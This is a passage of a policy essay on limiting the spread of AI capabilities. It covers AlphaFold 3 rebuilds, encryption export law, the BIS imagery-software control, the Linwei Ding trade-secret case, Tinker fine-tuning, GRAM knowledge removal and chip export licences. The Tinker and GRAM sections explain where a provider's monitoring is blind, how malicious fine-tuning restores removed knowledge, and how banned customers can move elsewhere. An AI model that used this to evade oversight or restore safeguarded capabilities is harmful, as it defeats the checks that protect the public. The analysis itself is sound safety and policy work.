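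These dates show when each model was released, not when it matched AlphaFold 3. A rebuild can match AlphaFold 3 on drug molecules and still do worse on antibodies or RNA, so a good score on one test would not show that it is as good overall. Several scientists praised Boltz-2 to Understanding AI, and those who needed an open model were generally using one of the earlier rebuilds instead of OpenFold's preview. That suggests the rebuilds are good enough for much practical work, but it is weaker evidence than a full comparison on the same molecules.

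Google's ban on commercial use also led some drug companies to fund a competitor, OpenFold. Drug companies could not use the server or the weights for their own research, and they did not want to depend on Alphabet, which owns a rival drug developer. Unlike the letter-writers at universities, they had plenty of money for computing. In return for their funding, OpenFold's backers got early access to its models and a vote on its research priorities. Understanding AI calculates that $17 million split 37 ways is cheaper than licensing a commercial model.

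The rebuilds have since made the field less dependent on DeepMind. *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team to concentrate on Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. According to *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph), scientists were not alarmed, partly because researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. If the website had been the only way to use such a model, scientists' research would have depended on Google's willingness to keep it running.

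In October 2026 Google announced that up to 200 European researchers would get direct access to five of its scientific models, including AlphaFold 3, along with $3 million in credits for its cloud computers. Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026) reports that Google had not said how it would choose the researchers. Shared equally, the credits would come to about $15,000 per researcher, which would pay for many predictions but very little of the work OpenFold had to do.

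### What the delay achieved

Withholding the code gave Google and Isomorphic a lead of several months. Chai-1 arrived after four months, and by the time Google released its own weights, at least one other group was about to publish or had just published a copy. Isomorphic could use the full model commercially throughout, and may have kept an advantage longer if the copies were less accurate. Within about a week of the paper, DeepMind promised to release the model, so pressure from scientists also limited how long the secrecy could last. DeepMind wanted the prestige of a *Nature* paper, which made it more exposed to such pressure than a company that publishes nothing.

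This lead hindered other scientists. For six months they could not run large studies with AlphaFold 3 or test it on new drug molecules, and several groups used time and computing power rebuilding a program that already existed. Some of that effort had lasting value, because OpenFold's code and data, unlike Google's, are open to everyone. Still, much of it would have been unnecessary if DeepMind had published its training code and processed data.

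It is harder to judge whether the delay also made anyone safer. Skipper mentioned biosecurity, but she was describing how *Nature* decides such cases in general. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, gave *Nature* a commercial reason, saying that the company had to balance scientists' access against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic.

The restrictions fit the commercial explanation better. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic from competitors but does little to stop a malicious person, who would ignore it. The limits on ligands could serve both purposes, since they hindered drug design and might also have hindered someone designing a poison. Reviewing each request for the weights could keep out both rivals and dangerous applicants. A company with both motives would have adopted much the same rules, so it is impossible to tell from the rules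 alone how much safety counted.

Withholding the training code was a weak safety measure, if safety was the aim, because Google had no say over who used the programs that other groups wrote from the paper. Trade-secret law could not have given Google that control either, since it does not protect what a company has already published. Keeping the method secret would have been a stronger measure, but DeepMind would have had to give up the *Nature* paper, and other scientists would have had even less to check.

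### How far the case applies to language models

AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to rebuild. The paper explained the method in detail, the original training data was public, and anyone rebuilding the model could test their progress against structures that laboratories had already determined. The developers of the leading language models publish much less about their methods and have no comparable public database to train on. Their models also do so many things that a competitor cannot easily tell whether a copy is complete.

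A company that keeps both its method and its code private might therefore stay ahead for longer than Google did. AlphaZero, an older DeepMind chess program, provides a little evidence on this. DeepMind described it in a paper but never released the code, and chess enthusiasts wrote their own version, Leela Chess Zero. In the discussion at Retraction Watch, one commenter called the copy clearly weaker than the original, while another replied that it had probably overtaken AlphaZero years ago. Neither gave test results, and AlphaZero's method was also at least partly public.

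Language models provide better, though indirect, evidence. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, even though the leading companies keep much of their training code and many of their methods private. Some competitors may have learned from distillation or from developers that publish their methods, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and others may have made the same discoveries independently. The estimate does not separate these causes, so it does not measure how much time a company gains by keeping its training code private.

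## Training software in law: encryption, imagery analysis and trade secrets

A company can keep its training code private, as Google did with AlphaFold 3, but it cannot stop others from writing a substitute. A government can forbid anyone to export such software, though some developers will claim a right to publish their work. The United States has required export licences for encryption software and, from 2020, for a type of program that trains neural networks on aerial images. It has also prosecuted an engineer who took Google's private training technology.

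### Encryption code as speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. President Clinton transferred control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but exporters still needed a licence for almost every country except Canada. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence.

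US export rules treated putting an encryption program on a website as exporting it, unless the person took precautions to keep foreign users out. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, printed code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. In Shevlane's terms, the government treated the printed page as information and the disk as a tool.

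Printed source code could be scanned and turned back into working software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and he came under a criminal investigation that ended without charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version, corrected the errors and produced a working program. The Commerce Department had foreseen this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which left authors unsure whether their books could be restricted.

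Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in a program of fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that followed the program step by step. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. It exempted the paper only in 1995, after he sued.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The government controlled encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which convert any input into an output of fixed length that nobody can practically reverse. Many hash functions were already public, and Bernstein wanted to show that a short program could turn one into an encryption system. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. Regulating training software poses a similar problem, because a little extra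 code can put unrestricted components to a restricted use.

In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. They regarded the licence requirement as a *prior restraint*, a rule that people must get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the application to the President. A rejected applicant could not appeal to a court.

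The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read, and that another program must translate it into *object code*, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. Cryptographers used source code much as mathematicians use equations. Judge T.G. Nelson disagreed. He compared encryption code to a building tool, and thought that most people who obtained it wanted to use it rather than read it. Both descriptions are accurate, and they correspond to the two sides of software that Shevlane distinguishes.

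The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999. A larger panel was due to rehear the case but never decided it.

A second case produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he might need a licence to send it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the constitution's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers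 use it to exchange ideas.

The judges did not strike down the licence requirement. They accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The evidence did not settle whether the licence requirement met this test. Because the Commerce Department had since changed its rules, the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

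The new rules, issued in January 2000, allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 the government dropped this notice requirement for programs that use standard encryption methods. These changes left most people who shared encryption code with no reason to sue, and the courts never finally decided whether the government could have kept its licence requirement.

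The Sixth Circuit's reasoning probably applies to the source code of training programs, since AI researchers also exchange methods in code. To require a licence for that code, a government would have to show a real harm and explain how the licence would reduce it when anyone abroad can write similar code. The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn a method, so weights look more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on.

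### Software that anyone can download

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, does not control most software that is public. Section 734.7 of its regulations excludes *published* software, meaning software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. An author can publish a program by posting it on a public website.

This exclusion did not cover encryption in the 1990s, so Bernstein and Junger could not rely on it. BIS still makes a few exceptions. For example, a file that a 3D printer can use to make a gun remains subject to the rules even after someone posts it online.

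There is no such exception for training software. PyTorch, a free library that originated at Meta, contains the basic parts for building and training neural networks. Megatron-LM, from the chip company Nvidia, divides the training of a large language model among many chips. Both are on public websites, so a person in China or Russia can download them without a BIS licence. The exclusion applies only to the software, so BIS can still require a licence for the chips that run it. BIS also separately restricts Americans from helping with certain foreign weapons programmes.

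A company's private improvements to Megatron-LM remain subject to the regulations because they are unpublished. The company can still usually send them abroad without a licence, because BIS's control list has no specific entry for general training software. If the company posts them on a public website, the regulations no longer apply to them. BIS also exempted published weights from its 2025 control on model weights, classification number 4E091.

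An owner can therefore escape a restriction on sending software to one foreign customer by publishing it for everybody. This seems perverse if the software is dangerous, but requiring a licence cannot bring back a program that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion for published software also spares researchers from asking permission each time they share a method. Its main weakness is that it takes no account of the period before publication, when a restriction could still have an effect.

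### One library for translation and targeting

It is difficult to separate harmful from harmless uses of training software because the same software can serve both. For example, one team can use PyTorch to train a model that translates English into French, and another can use it to train a model that picks out tanks in aerial photographs so that a weapon can aim at them.

In each case, the program takes an example, *x*, for which the correct answer, *y*, is known. The model, whose weights are written together as θ, assigns a probability to each possible answer. The program then calculates the *loss*, a measure of how far the model was from the correct answer:

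L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave it only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. PyTorch then adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

∇L(θ) is the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Real programs use refined versions of this formula and average over many examples at a time, but a programmer can write the basic loop in about five lines.

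For the translator, *x* is an English sentence and the French words produced so far, and *y* is the next French word. For the targeting system, *x* is part of a photograph and *y* is "tank", "lorry" or "neither". The targeting team also needs the model to mark the tank's position, which adds another term to the loss. The teams might choose different network designs, but PyTorch supplies the parts for both, and one popular design, the transformer, can handle both text and images. The important difference is in the examples, which the teams supply themselves and PyTorch's developers never see.

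A trained model is easier to judge than training software because its training has already narrowed what it can do. An inspector can test whether a targeting model finds tanks in photographs, and can confirm that a translation model does not. Examining PyTorch shows only that it can train a network. Large general-purpose models are also dual-use, but a developer that hosts one can monitor and refuse requests. If PyTorch's developers added a check that rejected pictures of tanks, any user could delete it from their own copy.

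The training data does not always show a network's purpose either. A relief agency looking for lorries after an earthquake might train a network on the same photographs as an army looking for supply convoys. To use the network in a weapon, the army would have to connect it to cameras and a guidance system. That work is more clearly military than the training, but it happens long after the army downloads the training library.

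### The imagery control of 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to avoid this problem by restricting one kind of training program but not the general libraries. Its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required exporters to get a licence to send such programs, classified as 0D521, to any country except Canada. The only exemption was for exports by or to US government agencies.

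The control applied to software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network that scans an image with small filters and combines what they detect into larger shapes. The software had to be for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and point clouds, which are sets of measured points that describe a surface. It also had to do all four of the following things:

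1. It let a user mark objects on the screen, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of the chosen object and examples of other things.
2. It adjusted the examples of the object to a common size, colour and orientation, so that they varied less.
3. It trained the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching the way the object was rotated.

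Software with all these functions would let an image analyst who could not program outline a few dozen missile launchers, start the training and then search a whole region for more. PyTorch has no screen for marking vehicles and is not specially designed for satellite images, so the definition did not cover it.

BIS did not explain why it drew the definition so narrowly. In November 2018 it had asked for comments on possible controls over much broader fields, including neural networks and computer vision, but a rule that broad would have affected a large part of the software industry. Even image analysis has many civilian uses, such as navigation for cars and drones (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). In *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), the law firm Hogan Lovells called the scope "highly circumscribed" but still advised companies that analyse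 aerial images to check their products.

BIS also chose a legal route suited to a narrow definition. It placed the software in a temporary series for items it wants to control quickly, before they have a permanent place on the list. BIS can identify an item in this series by its model number or by a somewhat broader description. The detail about matching rotations is so specific that BIS may have had a particular product in mind, although it named none.

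A temporary classification lasts one year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice, by a year each time, if it has proposed the control to other countries. A control that binds only American sellers leaves foreign competitors free to supply the same customers. BIS proposed this control within the first year through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, so BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023.

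The control appears to have lapsed on that date. A further extension would have required a senior official to find that it served national security or foreign policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to publish the decision. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these temporary controls, still gave the 2023 date in June 2026 and listed no amendment after January 2022. The software remains in the table, but this does not show that the control is in force, because the table also still lists an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. Unless BIS has moved the software to a permanent entry elsewhere on the list, exporters can now send it to most customers without a licence.

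### Whether narrow definitions can work

The short life of 0D521 does not prove that the approach was wrong. A regulator that defines controlled software by its functions does not need to know what each customer intends. An exporter can check its product against the list to see whether it needs a licence, and developers of general libraries can ignore the rule. In the encryption cases, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the government to control software based only on what it does.

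A narrow control can also delay the people it is aimed at. A skilled programmer could assemble the four functions from public parts, but an army or militia without such a programmer might depend on a finished product. A polished tool for marking, training and searching takes a lot of work to replace, unlike DialoGPT's missing decoder, and most honest users of neural networks don't need it. A narrow control is also easier to defend in court, because the Ninth Circuit distinguished the flow of scientific ideas from encryption products, and a commercial program with a graphical interface is closer to a product than a researcher's code is.

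A precise list of functions also shows sellers how to avoid the control. The software had to have all four functions to be covered, so a seller could leave out colour adjustment, or sell the marking tool and the training program separately and argue that neither met the definition. BIS could reply that the two were one product, but it would then be arguing about the seller's intentions, which the list was meant to avoid.

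Precise terms can also be unclear or go out of date. SPIE, the professional society for optics, complained in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that BIS had not defined several key terms, including "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern". In October 2020, nine months after the control began, Google researchers published the vision transformer, which recognises images without a convolutional network. A program that trained a vision transformer to find tanks would do the same job as the software BIS had restricted, but would arguably fall outside the definition.

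BIS could have updated its definition, which was only meant to be temporary, but better wording would not have closed the largest gap. The exclusion for published software would have exempted even a program with all four functions if someone had posted it for anyone to download. Narrow definitions therefore suit commercial products whose makers want to keep the code private, but offer much less protection against software that volunteers or university researchers are willing to give away.

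It is harder to say how much 0D521 achieved while it was in force. When BIS extended the classification in 2022, it explained the delays at Wassenaar but did not say how many licences exporters had requested or whether it had refused any.

### The theft of Google's training technology

Trade-secret law covers general training software without defining what the software does. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Others may still lawfully develop the same software independently.

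Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its models. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a revised indictment in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000. Prosecutors said he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company.

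The files described Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, and its systems built from graphics processors, the more common type of AI chip. They also covered a networking component, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as a single supercomputer. Megatron-LM is a public program that does part of this work, but Google had kept its own system secret.

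While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan referred to Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's identity card at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

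In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 14 counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which also requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while uploading the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

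The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also repay more than $189,000 and pay a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

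The law protected Google's property, and the purpose of the training hardly mattered. Ding would have committed the same offence if he had wanted to train a model to diagnose cancer, and Google could lawfully have published most of the software itself. The courts became involved only after the copying. A prison sentence cannot recover a file that someone has passed on, although the threat of one may deter other employees.

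Besides the files, Zhisuan would have needed a very large number of advanced chips to carry out its plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Software that coordinates ten thousand chips is of little use to a company that has only a few hundred. The parts written for TPUs would also need extensive changes to run on other chips.

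## Training offered as a service: Tinker and fine-tuning interfaces

A customer without the software or chips for training can rent the use of both. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched one such service, Tinker, in late 2025. According to the *Tinker* documentation, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company does the heavy calculation on its own cluster. Customers never receive the chips or the software that spreads the work across them.

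Tinker is the closest existing counterpart to a model interface such as GPT-3's, but it provides access to training tools rather than a finished model. Unlike GPT-3's users, who received text, Tinker's customers can download the model they have trained.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, needs far less data and computing than the original training because it starts from a model that already works. Tinker offers only fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers can choose among open-weight models with 4 billion to a trillion weights.

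Tinker leaves the model's own weights alone. It uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small set of extra numbers called an *adapter*. Suppose that one layer of a model contains a table, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Multiplying B by A produces a table the same size as W, and the model then behaves as if its weights were

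W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the number of columns in B, and α scales the adapter's effect. The two thin tables can't represent every change to W, but Thinking Machines Lab believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses.

The frozen weights are the same for every customer, so several training jobs can share the same hardware, which The Decoder says should reduce costs. The adapter is also easy to move because it takes up megabytes, while a full model takes up gigabytes.

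### One job from start to finish

In the University of Virginia's *A Hands-On Exercise for Graduate AI Agents Course*, students use Tinker to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to turn questions in English into SQL, a language for searching databases. Each training example contains a question, a description of the database and the correct query. The students set aside 200 examples for testing and train on the other 78,377 or so, in about 307 batches of 256.

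A student first tests the model with a few questions before training. A program on the student's computer then converts the training examples into tokens and sends them to Tinker in batches. For each batch, the program calls `forward_backward`, which runs the examples through the model and calculates how each number in the adapter should change, and then `optim_step`, which makes the changes. After the last batch, the student tests the model again with `sample`, which generates text, and saves the result.

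| Step | What Thinking Machines can see | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The customer's account and payment details | The customer |
| Choosing a model | Which model the customer wants | That model |
| Preparing the examples | Nothing, since this happens on the customer's computer | Nothing |
| Testing the original model | The questions and the answers | Any request |
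| Training | Every example, as tokens that it can turn back into text | A batch, or the rest of the run |
| Testing the trained model | The questions and the new answers | Any request |
| Saving and downloading | The finished adapter | The download |

Thinking Machines can therefore judge a customer's purpose much better than someone who publishes training code or sells chips. Anyone who looked at the student's batches would see that the project was not a weapon. But customers send their examples in batches, and the model starts learning from the first batch before the company has received the last. The company could withhold the adapter until it had reviewed all the examples, but customers would wait longer for their results.

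Some information about the customer's intentions can also stay on the customer's computer. A customer can write their own loss function. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference explains that when this function runs on the customer's side, it can use additional data, most of which never reaches the server. The server receives the tokens that the model should predict and the weight given to each, but not the formula for the loss. In reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones, the customer runs the scoring program, so Thinking Machines can see what the model wrote but may have to guess why the customer rewarded it.

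### What the company promises to check

Thinking Machines Lab removed Tinker's waiting list in December 2025, and anyone can now sign up. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate account information and confirm that they are not under sanctions or in an embargoed country. The standard terms do not require customers to explain their project or show professional credentials, information that Anthropic asks for before it grants access to its most sensitive cybersecurity features.

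Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor customers' data and use of the service, by machine or by hand, but is not obliged to. It can delete content, suspend an account immediately for a suspected violation, and limit or end access at any time without notice. It forbids uses that promote violence or harm, and any others it considers harmful "in our sole discretion".

The standard terms prohibit customers from uploading health information or transmitting malicious code, and these two rules show how difficult it is to sort projects by their data. They could stop a criminal from training a model to write viruses, but they would also stop a hospital from training on patient records and a security firm from training a model to recognise viruses. A large customer can negotiate an enterprise agreement that overrides the standard terms, so the company can make exceptions for customers it has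 reason to trust.

Close monitoring would also be commercially awkward. Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train its own models on customers' data, and reports strong interest from industries that handle sensitive information. It has added encryption, private network connections and logs that let an organisation's administrators see what their staff have done, but these features do not help Thinking Machines find out whether the customer itself is dangerous.

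Harmless-looking training data can change a model's behaviour in harmful ways, so even a provider that read all the data would miss some problems. The provider also needs to test the trained model, preferably alongside the original, to find out what else has changed. With Tinker, it would have to do this before the customer downloaded the trained model.

### What the customer takes away

Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* page says customers can save a model to continue training it later, to use it on Tinker, or to download it. The first two versions stay on the company's servers, and the owner can share them with other Tinker users and later stop sharing them. For the third, Tinker provides temporary download links, but downloaded files keep working after the links expire.

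The customer can attach a downloaded adapter to a public copy of the base model, or use the formula above to merge the two. Merging produces what Thinking Machines Lab calls "an ordinary model", which runs in standard software without Tinker. At that point the company can no longer see what people ask the model or stop them from using it.

Suspending a customer therefore cuts off access only to files still on the server. If Thinking Machines ends a contract for a reason other than a violation, it tries to keep the customer's files available for another 30 days. It makes no such promise to customers who break the rules, but they may already have downloaded a version saved partway through training.

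Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a large model of the company's own, released in July 2026. All 975 billion of its weights are public, and customers can also fine-tune it on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the downloaded weights and to every modified version. It prohibits using them to make biological weapons, attack power grids or write malicious code, and forbids users to remove the model's safeguards. Once Inkling is on someone else's machine, the company can enforce these rules only through a contract, as Google can with AlphaFold 3's weights.

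### Fine-tuning a closed model

OpenAI's fine-tuning service was a stricter form of arm's-length modification. The customer supplied examples, OpenAI trained a customised version of one of its models, and the customer used it through the API without receiving the weights. This let OpenAI test the model before anyone used it, switch it off and monitor later requests. OpenAI's fine-tuning process includes an automated moderation test, which apparently checks the model's refusals.

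OpenAI is now closing that service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not fine-tuned a model before. In July it extended this to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Customised models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January, so a business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity could use the result for little more than a week. In the developers' discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on training a model had been wasted. The same customer wrote that only variants of GPT-4.1 could be trained on examples and only o4-mini could be trained by reinforcement learning,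 so the newest models had apparently not been available for fine-tuning.

A Tinker customer with a downloaded model has no such deadline. A provider that keeps the weights on its server retains control over a customised model, but the customer can then lose the work for reasons unrelated to misuse. Businesses that want to build on their own data for years therefore have a good reason to prefer open weights, and the safety benefits of a closed service are lost when they leave it.

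When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw this kind of access, the software company Tessl reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. On Bedrock, Amazon deals with the customer and Anthropic supplies the model, so both companies have an interest in what the customer is training.

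### Removing knowledge before the customer starts

A provider that cannot judge every dataset could instead limit what the model knows before a customer begins training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

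GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons to every layer of a model, one group for each sensitive subject. For a text about viruses in the original training, the model makes predictions with both its general weights and the virology group. The training program then adjusts the virology group but changes the general weights only some of the time. Knowledge about viruses therefore collects mainly in that group, which the developer can later delete or switch off. On ordinary text, the program occasionally attaches one of the groups at random, so that the model learns to work with or without them.

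In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They compared GRAM with three other methods. The first, filtering, trains a separate model for each combination of subjects and leaves out the data for the rest. The second uses LoRA to add each subject to a filtered model as an adapter. The third, MaxEnt, is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

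Scores compare each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
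| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering with LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The last column matters most for a training service. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most knowledge, but fine-tuning on the forbidden subjects restored nearly all of it, which suggests that MaxEnt had only suppressed it. GRAM's score rose much less after fine-tuning. GRAM also produced five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs.

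Roland and colleagues repeated the virology test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and scored each model relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Malicious fine-tuning raised the smallest GRAM model's score from 0.70 to 1.09, restoring all of the lost performance. It raised the largest model's score only from 0.42 to 0.45. This is encouraging, but the larger models still had more knowledge of viruses than the smaller ones, and the two largest sizes had only one run each.

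LoRA did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests, so a provider could use adapters both to customise a model and to restrict access to dangerous knowledge. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on all four subjects together, scoring 0.95 on virology compared with 0.78 for the combined LoRA adapters. It also removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. After removal, GRAM's score on the sensitive subjects was down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because a filter cannot remove virology papers that aren't labelled as virology. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this may be GRAM's most useful advantage.

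The method is still a long way from commercial use. Anthropic has not applied it to its production models, and 5 billion weights is far fewer than Inkling's 975 billion. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how much they would help someone in a laboratory. They have not yet worked out how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions. Some subjects may be impossible to separate, since a model that is good at biology will also be fairly good at virology.

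If the method worked at full scale, it would help even with models that customers can download. A developer could leave the virology group out of the published file, so customers could not switch it back on. A customer with enough virology data could still teach the model the subject, and the training provider would then have to notice what was in that data.

### Running the same program elsewhere

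A customer whom Thinking Machines rejects can turn to similar services from other companies. Fireworks AI offers a training service that uses Tinker's own software development kit. Baseten provides functions with the same names as Tinker's and lets customers download the results. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server that performs the same operations as Tinker and can train all the weights as well as adapters. A customer could probably move a Tinker project to one of these services without rewriting much code.

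The customer may not need a provider. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* guide introduces TuFT, a program that accepts the same commands as Tinker but can run on the user's own chips. Its developers tested it on two Nvidia A100s. A ban from Tinker would therefore be little more than an inconvenience for someone working with a small model.

Customers also need less skill than before. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), reports a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The company says the training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error on new data by about 15%. This is a company's account of its own product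 on one task, but it fits the general trend towards cheaper and easier training.

Very large models are harder to move. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion weights needs a terabyte of chip memory just to run, so it has to be spread over several machines. The paper also surveys research on the inner workings of open-weight models and finds that 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023 still used weak models, which scored below 40% on a common test of general knowledge. Much better models were free to download, but many researchers probably lacked the hardware or engineers to work with them.

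NDIF is a shared academic service that runs researchers' experiments on large models and returns the results. Users can inspect and change a model's internal calculations and write training loops. The service is close to the facility Shevlane wanted for outside researchers, except that NDIF's models are already public. Researchers use NDIF for its computing power, and many of Tinker's customers use Tinker for the same reason. Thinking Machines Lab says Tinker's first users were experienced AI researchers who wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of managing their own chips.

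How effectively a training provider can stop a customer by refusing service depends on how hard it would be for the customer to find other chips. Somebody can fine-tune a model with a billion weights without Tinker, but fine-tuning one with a trillion requires either a cluster or a provider, and a refusal will stop the customer only if the other providers refuse as well.

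## Export licences for chips, and briefly for model weights

A customer whom Thinking Machines turns away could also buy chips and do the training alone. The United States tries to block that option for whole countries, above all China, by requiring an export licence for the most powerful AI chips.

An exporter applies to BIS, describes the goods and names the recipient. BIS announces in advance whether it will normally approve each kind of application (a *presumption of approval*), normally refuse it (a *presumption of denial*) or decide case by case. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced AI chips, so BIS also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, under the *foreign direct product rule*. This lets it require a US licence for a chip that travels from Taiwan to China without entering the United States.

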